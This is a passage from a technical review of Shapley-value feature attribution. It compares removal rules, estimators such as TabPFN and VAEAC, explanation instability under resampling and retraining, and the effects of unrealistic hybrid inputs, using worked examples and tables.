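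| Known feature | Part no method can remove | Estimation error of marginal removal | Total score of marginal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 1,170 | 330 | 1,500 |
| Home | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |
| Average | 2,085 | 615 | 2,700 |

A perfect conditional estimator would score 2,085. Marginal removal scores only 29% more, even though its estimates are off by 15 to 30 points, so the ratio of two scores understates how much the methods differ. The difference between two scores is more useful because the part of each score that no method can remove cancels out.

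For real data that part is usually unknown. But the drug-use data have only ten features, all of them yes-or-no, so Frye and colleagues could calculate the best possible score by matching rows:

| Estimator | Score | Score minus the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | 0.0441 | 0.0005 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.0536 | 0.0100 |
| Marginal removal | 0.0634 | 0.0198 |

Marginal removal has a raw score 44% higher than the surrogate's, but its estimation error is about 40 times as large. This comparison is also the best evidence that regularisation can work. However, the data suit a surrogate well because rows with the same answers are common.

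A low MSE_v does not guarantee accurate Shapley values. MSE_v measures errors in v, some of which cancel in the Shapley formula. The version that Olsen and colleagues use also weights all coalitions equally, whereas the Shapley formula does not. In their simulations, though, methods with a low MSE_v tended to have accurate Shapley values.

### The TabPFN comparison

Training thousands of separate regressions can take days. TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, avoids most of that work. Given a table of examples and new rows, it predicts the new rows' outcomes in one pass, with no further training. Olsen and Christensen used it as the regression for each coalition and compared it with the earlier methods on the same datasets. The table gives the MSE_v scores (lower is better), with ranges covering different versions of TabPFN.

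| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel weighting | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Linear regression per coalition | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Random forest per coalition | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
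| TabPFN per coalition | 1.135–1.138 | 0.125–0.126 | 0.129–0.145 | 0.029–0.030 |

The abalone model predicts a shellfish's age from seven measurements of its size and weight, which have an average correlation of 0.89. TabPFN has the best score on this dataset, about 1.14. The part of the score that no method can remove can't be much larger than 1.14, so estimation error makes up at least about 87% of marginal removal's score of 8.679. It is unknown how much of TabPFN's own score is estimation error. TabPFN scores only slightly better than VAEAC, and its main advantage is speed. On a version of the data that also includes the animal's sex, TabPFN took about 4 minutes on a graphics card, while VAEAC took nearly 12 hours on an ordinary processor.

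On the wine data, most versions of TabPFN do little or no better than marginal removal. Fitting a separate random forest to each coalition gives a score of 0.071, so at least 45% of even TabPFN's best score is estimation error. The wine model is a random forest, whose output jumps at thresholds, while TabPFN tends to produce smooth predictions. Olsen and Christensen also saw TabPFN get worse in their simulations when they replaced the explained model with a random forest. Kernel weighting, a much simpler method, also beats TabPFN on the wine data, probably in part because it runs the wine model on every completed input and so doesn't have to learn where the jumps are.

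The diabetes data cover the same 442 patients for whom exact matching gave all ten features identical credit. With only 332 training rows, fitting one linear regression per coalition scores 0.126, almost the same as TabPFN. The explained model is linear, so a linear regression has roughly the right form, and it has few coefficients to estimate.

TabPFN did badly when Olsen and Christensen gave it complete rows as examples and left the removed features blank in the cases to predict. Higher scores are worse, and one version used this way scored 5.960 on the abalone data and 0.404 on the diabetes data, about twice the score of marginal removal. Olsen and Christensen suspect that tables with whole columns missing were rare in TabPFN's pre-training.

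All these scores measure only how close an estimate comes to the conditional average, so marginal removal's 8.679 does not mean that it calculated marginal values badly.

### Error against the number of rows

Zhao and colleagues measured how quickly explanations stabilize as rows are added. They explained a model that predicts hourly bike rentals (15,379 training rows) and one that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 (32,561 training rows). For each removal rule, they computed Shapley values from random samples of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows. To calculate the observation bias, they used the result from the full training set to approximate the result from unlimited data.

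Baseline removal had no observation bias at any sample size, as the theory predicts. Marginal, product-of-marginals and uniform removal stabilized by about 1,000 rows. The surrogate model, the only conditional estimator in this test, needed far more rows. On the income data, its observation bias at 10,000 rows was still much higher than that of the other removal rules.

The reference probably makes the surrogate look better than it is. If 10,000 rows are too few to train the surrogate, 32,561 may also be too few, which would make the reference inaccurate. However, two neural networks can differ because of random choices in their training, and this measure counts those differences as observation bias. The experiment also leaves out structural bias, so the other rules' stable results may be consistently wrong if the target is the conditional value.

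### Cases at the edge of the data

An average over many cases can hide large errors in a few of them. *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (Olsen, 2023) revisits one of the eight-feature simulations, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features, and examines the 250 explained cases individually. The same cases had large errors under every method, and these were the cases furthest from the centre of the training data.

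Flexible methods have few rows to learn from at the edge, but even the Gaussian model, whose assumption was correct here, did worse there, probably because errors in its estimated correlations have a larger effect when the known values are extreme. With two features in standard units, the estimated mean of the removed feature is the estimated correlation times the known value, so if the correlation is off by 0.03, the mean is off by 0.03 when the known value is 1 and by 0.09 when it is 3.

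Scale explains part of this pattern. The simulated model contains terms that grow with the cube of the features, so cases at the edge tend to have extreme predictions and large Shapley values, and the errors are measured in absolute units. Olsen notes that larger errors go with predictions far from the average, and that most methods still found the truly influential features in the three cases he plotted. A rough ranking of features may therefore still be correct at the edge even when the estimated Shapley values are unreliable.

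An experiment by Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem of scale because the correct value is zero. They added a noise feature, unrelated to all the others, to both the bike-rental and the income data. The noise follows a standard bell curve centered on 0 in 99.9% of rows and on 10 in the remaining 0.1%. They trained a surrogate on each full training set and explained 100 predictions of each kind. The surrogate gave the noise feature high importance when its value was near 10.

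At 0.1% of the rows, there would be about 15 such cases in the bike rental training set and 33 in the income training set. So a feature can receive false credit even when its value is not unique, because a few dozen similar rows among tens of thousands can be too few for a network to learn that the feature is irrelevant.

Tuning on held-out data would barely reveal this error, because a squared estimation error 50 times as large on the rare cases as on the others would raise the average by only about 5%.

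## Explanations that change with the sample or the retrained model

An analyst who explains the same case twice can get two different results. The software may have drawn different background rows or sampled different coalitions, which adds noise to the explanation of a single model. Someone may also have retrained the model in between, in which case both explanations may be correct because they describe different models.

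### Too few background rows

Take a bank model that adds 2 points to an applicant's score for every $1,000 of income and 4 points for every year in the current job. Under marginal removal, a removed feature takes its values from the background rows. Because the model is linear, averaging its outputs over those rows gives the same result as plugging in the background mean. Revealing the income therefore changes the output by the same amount whether or not the years are known:

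φ_income = 2 × (income − mean background income)

Any error in the background mean carries over directly into the Shapley value. If the sampled rows have a mean income $3,000 too high, income's Shapley value is 6 points too low for every applicant explained with those rows.

The mean of a feature over K randomly drawn rows has a standard error of σ/√K, where σ is the feature's standard deviation. Suppose σ is $30,000 for income and 10 years for time in the job, and the two features are uncorrelated. An applicant earns $15,000 more than average and has been in the job 6.5 years longer than average, so the correct Shapley values are 30 points for income and 26 for time in the job.

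| Background rows | Typical error, income | Typical error, years in job | Chance that two runs disagree on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 8 | 48% |
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 41% |
| 400 | 3 | 2 | 23% |
| 1,600 | 1.5 | 1 | 3% |

Halving the error takes four times as many background rows, and therefore four times as many model evaluations. With ten features, running the model on every coalition with each of 100 background rows takes 102,400 evaluations for a single explanation.

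### Too few coalitions

In this linear model, each feature adds the same amount in every order, so sampling the orders adds no error. When features interact, the amount can depend on the order, and sampling can add error. In the first version of the loan case, the job adds 100 points if it comes first and 150 if it comes second, so software that samples only one order reports 100 or 150 instead of the correct 125.

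The problem is worse for text, where every word or word fragment can be a feature. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared feature rankings across runs with different random choices. With 25 to 200 sampled inputs per explanation, the average rank correlation between runs was only 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. More samples made the rankings more consistent.

Software can also use a fixed number of samples more efficiently by giving some features more samples than others. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tested such a method by explaining 30 predictions of an income classifier 50 times each. The method kept errors in the top two or top five features within a preset limit of 10% or 20%. Ordinary sampling, which divides the same total equally among features, often exceeded the limit.

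### How often repeated runs disagree

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations vary at the settings people normally use. They trained five types of model on four datasets and explained each test case five times, each time with a new random draw of 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. They then compared all ten pairs of runs. These are their results for one of the models, a neural network for tabular data:

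| Dataset | Rows | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | 988 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% | 5.9% |
| US incomes | 45,960 | 24% | – |
| Late loan payments | 45,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

The attributions were almost identical in size across runs. Their ranks changed because many features had similar attributions, as income and years in the job do in the linear example.

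Hwang and colleagues also varied the size of the background dataset from 25 to 1,600 rows. On the late-payment data, using 1,600 rows reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. This fits a 2023 study they cite, in which Han Yuan and colleagues found that explanations of deep-learning models became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows.

The experiment did not fully separate the effect of background rows from that of sampled coalitions, but two results help distinguish them. The diabetes data has only eight features, so the software could cover every coalition, and disagreement fell to about zero once every run used all the training rows. The German data has 16 features, and the runs covered at most 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions. Even with all the training rows as background, 9–13% of pairs disagreed about the top three features. Since the background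 rows were the same in every run, this disagreement probably came from the sampling of coalitions.

Explanations of confident predictions were sometimes unstable. The network gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run listed the loan amount, existing loans and loan duration as the main reasons, while another listed savings, checking account and credit history. This case was extreme. For the median German applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Across the datasets, explanations were generally more stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, but several models showed the reverse on the late-payment data. This may be because only 6.7% of those borrowers paid late. A confident prediction of 3% is therefore less than 4 percentage points from the average, and when that difference is divided among ten features,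 a little noise can reorder them.

Explanations that are stable between runs can also be misleading. Some analysts replace the background with a few cluster centres, which hardly change between runs. For a decision tree on the late-payment data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data in 89% of comparisons when cluster centres were the background, and in 6% when 100 random rows were. The cluster centres reduced observation bias, but they added structural bias because their distribution differs from that of the data.

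Switching to another explanation method may not help either. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP's rankings were the most stable among the methods it compared.

Rerunning a conditional estimator reveals even less about its error. On the diabetes data, the top feature differed in 5–6% of pairs with conditional inference trees, compared with 7–9% with marginal removal. But these reruns changed only the random draws of replacement values. The trees learned the dependence between features from the same 313 rows each time, so any error from having too few rows was repeated in every run.

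### Why average rankings are steadier

Analysts usually summarise SHAP values for a whole model as a global ranking, which orders the features by their average absolute Shapley value over many cases (Kim, Choi and colleagues, *φ-Table*, 2025). Such a ranking can be stable even if the explanations of single cases, which Hwang and colleagues compared, are unstable.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out that, for a fixed model, the Shapley values of independent test cases behave like independent draws from one distribution. The standard error of their average therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If income and years in the job follow bell curves in the linear example, their average absolute Shapley values are about 48 and 32 points. A random sample of 50 applicants would rank the two features correctly more than 99% of the time.

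Averaging also cancels most of the error from a poor background sample. If the background mean is $3,000 too high, income's Shapley value falls by 6 points for everyone. Its absolute value then gets smaller for most people with above-average incomes and larger for those with below-average incomes, so the global importance of income changes by only about a quarter of a point. A stable global ranking is therefore weak evidence that an applicant has been given the correct main reason for a decision.

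### Equally accurate models with opposite rankings

Retraining can change an explanation even if the predictions barely change. In the earlier example of one price recorded in two currencies, both formulas give the same output for every real case, so accuracy tests cannot distinguish them and training could produce either one. Yet marginal removal ranks the two prices in opposite orders under the two formulas. Each ranking is correct for its own model but describes the data poorly, because the two prices carry the same information.

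Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can have all of the following properties if retrained models put some pair of features in opposite orders:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking has no ties.

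The proof takes two features, say income and savings, whose attributions have opposite orders in two models. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above savings. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models. But savings has the larger attribution in one of them, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from its assumption. The assumption is easy to justify when two features play the same role in the data, since swapping them in any model gives an equally accurate model with the attributions swapped. Correlation alone does not justify it, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it does. In loan data from Lending Club, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, and Caraker and colleagues found no unstable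 pairs. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and which one ranked higher was close to random.

To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

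Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs, though they put the chance of detecting one at 32% in one place and about 60% in another. But 20 models can also produce false alarms. A pair whose order truly reverses in 5% of models has about an 8% chance of crossing the threshold, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily be counted as unstable. A dataset also counts as unstable if its only unstable pair consists of unimportant features, so the survey does not show that 68% of datasets have an unreliable top feature.

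How much the top-ranked features change after retraining depends on the model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared global rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of retrained models. Two tree-based methods usually kept at least four of their top five features, while a neural network kept only two or three on average. The tree-based rankings looked less stable over all 47 features, with rank correlations of 0.76–0.79, because the many features with almost no importance kept changing places.

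For neural networks on the breast cancer data, retraining changed the explanations far more than changing the background sample did. Caraker and colleagues explained one network 20 times with different sets of 50 background rows, and 11% of feature pairs were unstable. With 200 rows, the figure fell to 4%. When they retrained the network 20 times, 87% of pairs were unstable. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explanation on their small datasets, but it caused less on their large ones.

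Lenders have to give rejected applicants reasons, so this instability can have legal consequences. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with five correlated income features and 25 retrained models. For 43% of rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used. Fixing the random seed would make the reason repeatable, but it would be just as arbitrary.

Conditional removal solves part of the problem because it runs the model only on realistic inputs, so two models that agree on all such inputs get the same values. But retrained models rarely agree exactly. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional rankings can still flip if two features have equal effects. Their values are then nearly tied, so a small difference between models can reverse their order.

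### Boosted trees and the first split

Boosted trees can favour one of several correlated features because the algorithm builds them in sequence, with each new tree predicting the errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose income and savings carry nearly the same information, and the first tree happens to split on income. That split removes much of what both features could explain. The remaining errors fit income slightly better, because the first tree captured income's effect only roughly, so later trees tend to split on income again. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) calls this first-mover bias.

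Their most direct test used simulated data with groups of five equally important features and a correlation of 0.9 within each group. As they added trees to a single model, the explanations assigned more and more of a group's importance to one feature. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the explanations, this concentration did not grow.

Their other main comparison is weaker evidence. When features within a group had a correlation of 0.95, a single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of any method tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.927 between runs. It was also the least reproducible when the features were uncorrelated, at 0.955, so correlation between features explains only part of its instability.

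The effect is also smaller than the theory in *The Attribution Impossibility* predicts. Once a model has used one of two features with correlation ρ, the part of the other that is still new has a variance of 1 − ρ². From this, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the others, or 5.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. They measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

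Models can differ because of the data sample as well as random choices during training. Caraker and colleagues varied the simulated dataset and the training seed separately, with a correlation of 0.9. When they explained only the best single model, as is usual, the dataset accounted for 38% of the variation in feature importance and the seed for 41%. Averaging explanations over independently trained models greatly reduced the variation due to the seed. But this average describes a family of models, and a rejected applicant may need an explanation of the one the bank used.

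### What a confidence interval covers

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Gnasso's intervals are for conditional importance over a whole dataset, so they do not cover the explanation of a single case. They also apply to one given model, so they leave out the variation from retraining.

The quantity they estimate is the Shapley value of

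V(S) = −E[ (f(X) − v(S))² ]

which measures how well the features in S predict the model's output. In the loan case, the output has a variance of 7,704 when nothing is known, 1,170 when the job is known, 3,000 when the home is known and zero when both are. The job therefore removes 6,534 if it comes first and 3,000 if it comes second, for an average of 4,767, or 62% of the total. The home gets the other 38%.

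To estimate this, Gnasso's method learns the dependence between features from one part of the data and calculates an importance for each case in the rest. It rotates the parts until every case has an importance, then averages these values. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it should contain the true importance in 95% of repeated samples.

In simulations with 500 rows and five uncorrelated features, the method's intervals contained the true values in 91–96% of samples. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, this fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, because the method underestimated how much its estimates varied. Adding rows did not fix this. When the method assumed the wrong form of dependence between two features, the intervals contained the true values in 80% and 88% of samples.

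The removal rule also determines which quantity an interval estimates. In another of Gnasso's simulations, the model did not use a feature that had a correlation of 0.8 with one it used. The feature's conditional interval excluded zero in all 60 samples, while a marginal interval built in the same way did so in 5%. Both results were correct, since the feature's conditional importance was 1.28 and its marginal importance was zero.

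An interval therefore cannot reveal structural bias. Suppose an analyst wants the conditional value of the loan applicant's job, which is 48 points, but uses marginal removal, which converges to 53. The spread of the marginal estimate follows from the shares of applicants with each combination of job and home:

| Background rows | Typical 95% interval | Samples in which it contains 53 | Samples in which it contains 48 |
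|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 ± 12.8 | 95% | 88% |
| 400 | 53 ± 6.4 | 95% | 67% |
| 1,600 | 53 ± 3.2 | 95% | 14% |
| 6,400 | 53 ± 1.6 | 95% | about 0% |

The analyst sees only the intervals, which narrow and agree better across samples as the data grow. The estimates from every sample falsely assume that jobs and homes are independent, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. A score on held-out cases, such as MSE_v, can reveal it if a conditional estimator does better.

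## Removal rules that create unrealistic inputs

When features depend on each other, marginal removal runs the model on combinations of values that rarely or never occur. Training gives the model little information about what to output for such inputs, but those outputs still affect the Shapley values. Masking part of an image or text causes the same problem.

### How marginal removal builds a hybrid input

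Suppose a bank explains its model's score for a client who is 20 years old and has one year of work experience. One of the background rows describes a client aged 50 with 25 years of experience. Marginal removal keeps the known features of the first client and takes the rest from the second:

| Known features | Age | Years of experience | Does such a client exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | Yes, the background client |
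| Age | 20 | 25 | No |
| Experience | 50 | 1 | Perhaps, but rarely |
| Both | 20 | 1 | Yes, the explained client |

The client in the second row would have started work five years before being born. The model still returns a score, which counts as much towards v(age) as the score of a realistic 20-year-old. Most of the older clients in the background data create similarly impossible inputs. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) give a similar example in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. If a model includes both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column to test its importance means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

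The other simple rules have the same problem. Product-of-marginals and uniform removal draw each removed feature separately, so they can create impossible clients even when every feature is removed. Baseline removal replaces the removed features with values from one reference input, which may itself be unrealistic. If the reference is the average client, a yes-or-no feature such as home ownership gets a value like 0.6, which no client has.

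### The same predictions with different attributions

A small example shows how much these inputs can matter. Suppose two features always have the same value, so that the only real rows are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and both are equally common. The model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

On both real rows x₁ − x₂ is zero, so the prediction equals x₁ whatever the value of c. Marginal removal also runs the model on (1, −1), where the output is 1 + 2c, and on (−1, 1), where it is −1 − 2c. For the case (1, 1), this gives:

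| Known features | Inputs averaged | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 + c |
| x₂ | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | −c |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

The first feature adds 1 + c when it comes first and 1 − (−c) = 1 + c when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1 + c. The second feature's value is −c. With c = 0 the attributions are (1, 0), and with c = 3 they are (4, −3). Conditional removal gives (0.5, 0.5) for every c, because it never runs the model on the two impossible inputs.

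As in the earlier example of one price in two currencies, accuracy on real rows doesn't determine c, so c depends on some detail of the training method. In gradient descent, every real row changes both weights by the same amount. If this model starts with weights of 4.5 on x₁ and −2.5 on x₂, it ends with 4 and −3. If both weights start at zero, they both end at 0.5. A small penalty on squared weights also leads to nearly equal weights.

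In the currency example, both attributions stayed between zero and the total. Here they can have opposite signs and be arbitrarily large. With c = 100, they would be 101 and −100 for a prediction of 1.

If two features are only nearly identical, the data determine c only imprecisely. In a linear regression, a correlation of ρ between the features multiplies the standard error of c by 1/√(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.99 this factor is about 7, so the analyst needs about 50 times as many rows for the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

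The attributions (4, −3) are still true to the model, which computes 4x₁ − 3x₂, but not to the data. Whether users should want such attributions is a separate dispute.

### Impossible inputs and wrong weights

Zhao and colleagues separate the two sources of structural bias by sorting the replacement values into those that can occur together with the known features and those that cannot:

v_∞(S) − v(S) = Σ_impossible q(r) f(x_S, r) + Σ_possible [ q(r) − p(r given x_S) ] f(x_S, r)

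Here r is a set of replacement values, q(r) is how often the removal rule uses it, and p(r given x_S) is how often it really occurs with the known values. The first sum covers impossible inputs, and the second covers possible ones.

With c = 3, the two coalitions that contain one feature have these errors:

| Known feature | True v | Marginal v | Error from impossible inputs | Error from wrong weights |
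|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 4 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | −3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |

When x₁ is known, the real row (1, 1) should have a weight of 1 but gets one half, which lowers the result by 0.5. The impossible row (1, −1) gets the other half and has an output of 7, so it adds 3.5. In the Shapley value of x₁, the two wrong-weight errors cancel, and the impossible inputs contribute all of the 3.5-point error. In the loan case, by contrast, the error came entirely from wrong weights.

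The split depends on the zero point of the model's output scale, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues do not mention. If this model output 100 points more for every input, the two errors for x₁ would become +53.5 and −50.5, but their sum would still be 3 and the Shapley values would not change. So the sizes of the two errors in a single coalition mean little on their own.

### Random forests and neural networks outside their data

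A linear model continues in a straight line outside its training data, but more flexible models behave less predictably there. Hooker and colleagues studied this with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling creates the same hybrid inputs as marginal removal of a single feature, although permutation importance is not a Shapley value. They note that some Shapley implementations share this structure and can mislead in the same way.

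Hooker and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between a fixed function and an estimated one. If the function is known and fixed, shuffling a feature accurately shows how the output responds when that feature alone changes, although such a change may be unrealistic. If the model is an estimate of a real-world relationship, and the analyst wants to know which features matter in that relationship, the model's errors outside the data distort the answer. Hooker and colleagues address the second use and set aside audits of a fixed model.

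In their main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the other weights ranged from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows. When the features were independent, all three types of model ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

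Large errors don't always require a flexible model. A linear model can also go badly wrong when one feature copies another, as the attributions (4, −3) illustrate. Hooker and colleagues conclude that large errors require both correlated features and a flexible model, which is true of their simulation because a correlation of 0.9 and very little noise left enough information to estimate the linear weights well.

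In a second version, the two correlated features had weights of 0.8, and the simulations used between 100 and 5,000 rows. As the number of rows grew, the exaggerated ranking disappeared at low correlations, but at high correlations it only shrank and remained even with 5,000 rows.

In a simpler simulation, the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. A forest's predictions depended almost only on x₁ within the 200 training rows. Its error came mainly from outside those rows, where its predictions depended on both features.

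Each tree in a forest divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same box. An input with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1 has no training rows near it, so its box has to extend to rows farther away. In some trees the box extends to rows where both features are high, and the tree correctly predicts about 0.9. In others it extends to rows where both are low, and the tree predicts about 0.1. If a third of the trees predict 0.1, the forest predicts about 0.63. Replacing x₂ has then changed the prediction by 0.27, although x₂ has no effect on the outcome.

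Hooker and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind and found that the networks' predictions differed much more for inputs outside the training distribution than for inputs within it. An importance score from any single network therefore depends partly on chance.

Evidence from real data is harder to interpret. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of the paper, Hooker and Mentch (2019) used a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its column and kept the same forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Extrapolation could explain the difference, but so could redundancy, because a new forest can learn to use other features that carry similar information, such as the month. Hooker and Mentch prove that retraining lowers the importance of correlated features even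 in linear models, where extrapolation is not the cause.

### Measuring the drift with a classifier

To find out how common unrealistic inputs are, Zhao and colleagues trained a second model to tell real rows from hybrid ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Create hybrid inputs with uniform removal and label them 0.
2. Label the rows of the training set 1.
3. Train a classifier on both, so that its score estimates the probability that an input is real.
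4. Score the hybrid inputs from each removal rule and count as out-of-distribution every input that scores below 0.3.

They also used total variation distance to compare the distribution of scores for hybrid inputs with that for training rows. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Removal rule | Bike rentals: out-of-distribution rate | Bike rentals: distance | Census income: out-of-distribution rate | Census income: distance |
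|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.903 |
| Product of marginals | 0.757 | 0.770 | 0.690 | 0.729 |
| Baseline | 0.666 | 0.696 | 0.756 | 0.804 |
| Marginal | 0.538 | 0.578 | 0.448 | 0.524 |

Marginal removal did best on both datasets, probably because the values it takes from another row occur together in that row. Even so, about half of its inputs counted as out-of-distribution. The scores of the training and test rows overlapped, so the classifier had not simply memorised its training rows.

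A few dependent features can be enough to produce rates this high. The samples follow the weights in the Shapley formula, which give every coalition size from zero to d − 1 the same total weight. With the 11 features of the bike data, a coalition drawn this way contains exactly one feature of a given pair about 36% of the time. A single pair of closely linked features can therefore make up to about a third of the inputs unrealistic. Under the same weights, one coalition in 11 is empty, and marginal removal then uses a whole real row. Leaving out those rows could raise marginal removal's rate of unrealistic inputs on the bike data from 54% to as much as 59%.

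The rates depend on choices that Zhao and colleagues made in building the test. By their own definition, an out-of-distribution input is one that cannot occur, but a classifier can only estimate how common it is in one dataset relative to another. If the classifier is perfect and has equally many examples of both kinds, its score for an input is

score = p / (p + u)

where p is how common the input is among real rows and u is how common it is among the inputs created by uniform removal. A score below 0.3 means that p is less than about 43% of u. An input that is half as common among real rows as among the uniform ones scores 0.33, so it passes at a threshold of 0.3 and fails at 0.5. Real but unusual people can fail too.

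The classifier matters as much as the threshold. A very poor classifier would score every input near 0.5 and flag none as out-of-distribution. The classifier in this test learned to recognise inputs produced by uniform removal, which are often wildly unrealistic, so it may miss subtler impossibilities in inputs produced by marginal removal.

Zhao and colleagues propose the rate as an indirect way to assess structural bias. But the rate says nothing about what the model outputs for the unrealistic inputs. In the example with two identical features, half of the sampled coalitions contain exactly one feature, and half of the inputs for those coalitions are impossible. The rate is therefore 25% for every value of c:

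| c | Output for the impossible input (1, −1) | Attributions at (1, 1) | Error in the attribution of x₁ | Out-of-distribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | (4, −3) | 3.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 201 | (101, −100) | 100.5 | 25% |

With c = −0.5, the attributions match the conditional ones exactly, even though the features are completely dependent. This is an exception to Sarpong and Commey's claim that marginal and conditional Shapley values differ whenever the features are dependent. The loan case is the opposite, with a rate of zero but an error of 5 points.

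### Two features with nearly the same information

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the error in the attributions themselves. Each dataset has a pair of nearly redundant features. In the bike data the pair has a correlation of 0.99, and in the census data the two features hold identical information on different scales. If the target is the conditional value, the census pair should get exactly equal credit, like the two prices, and the bike pair nearly equal credit.

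The comparison covered explanations of 100 predictions from each dataset. On the bike data, baseline, marginal, product-of-marginals and uniform removal all gave one feature of the pair much more importance than the other, and so did TreeSHAP. On the census data, the same five methods gave importance to only one feature of the pair. A surrogate model did better. It gave similar importance to the two bike features and some importance to both census features, though in unequal amounts.

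This confirms that the five methods can miss shared information, but it doesn't show that unrealistic inputs were the cause. The explained models were boosted trees, which can favour one of several correlated features. They may therefore rely on one feature of each pair much more than on the other. Marginal removal would then give the two features unequal credit even if its inputs were realistic.

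Zhao and colleagues attribute the unequal credit the surrogate gives the two census features to structural bias. The cause could just as well be observation bias, since a network trained on a finite number of rows may not learn that two features are interchangeable.

### How far a change to the model can move its attributions

A general bound covers any two models, whatever their form. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare the Shapley values that two models f and f′ give to the same case, assuming that the software computes v exactly. They prove that

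‖φ(f) − φ(f′)‖ ≤ 2√d × (largest difference between f and f′)

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all d attributions. The largest difference is over all inputs for baseline and marginal removal, but over just the realistic inputs for conditional removal.

If the two models differ by at most δ on every input that the removal rule uses, their values of v also differ by at most δ. By the earlier bound on errors in v, each Shapley value then changes by at most 2δ, so with d features the vector of Shapley values changes by at most 2δ√d in Euclidean length.

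The models with c = 0 and c = 3 agree on both real rows, so under conditional removal the bound is zero and the attributions are the same. On the four inputs that marginal removal uses, the models differ by up to 6, which gives a bound of about 17. The attributions actually change from (1, 0) to (4, −3), a distance of about 4.2. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often much too cautious because they cover the worst case.

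They say a method has weak implementation invariance if it guarantees equal attributions for two models that agree on every possible input, and strong implementation invariance if agreement on realistic inputs is enough. Every removal-based method has the weak form, but of the three removal rules they study, only conditional removal has the strong form. The difference matters when a company replaces a large model with a smaller copy. If the copy learns to match the original only on real rows, the two models may make almost the same predictions for customers but have quite different marginal attributions. More generally, a model's behaviour outside the data can make an explanation hide what the model relies on.

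The out-of-distribution rate limits how large the effect of unrealistic inputs can be, although the actual effect may be far smaller. Suppose two models output probabilities and agree on all realistic inputs. They can differ only on unrealistic inputs, by at most 1 on each. If marginal removal creates unrealistic inputs 45% of the time, roughly the rate that Zhao and colleagues found on the census data, the two models' values of v can differ by up to 45 percentage points on average.

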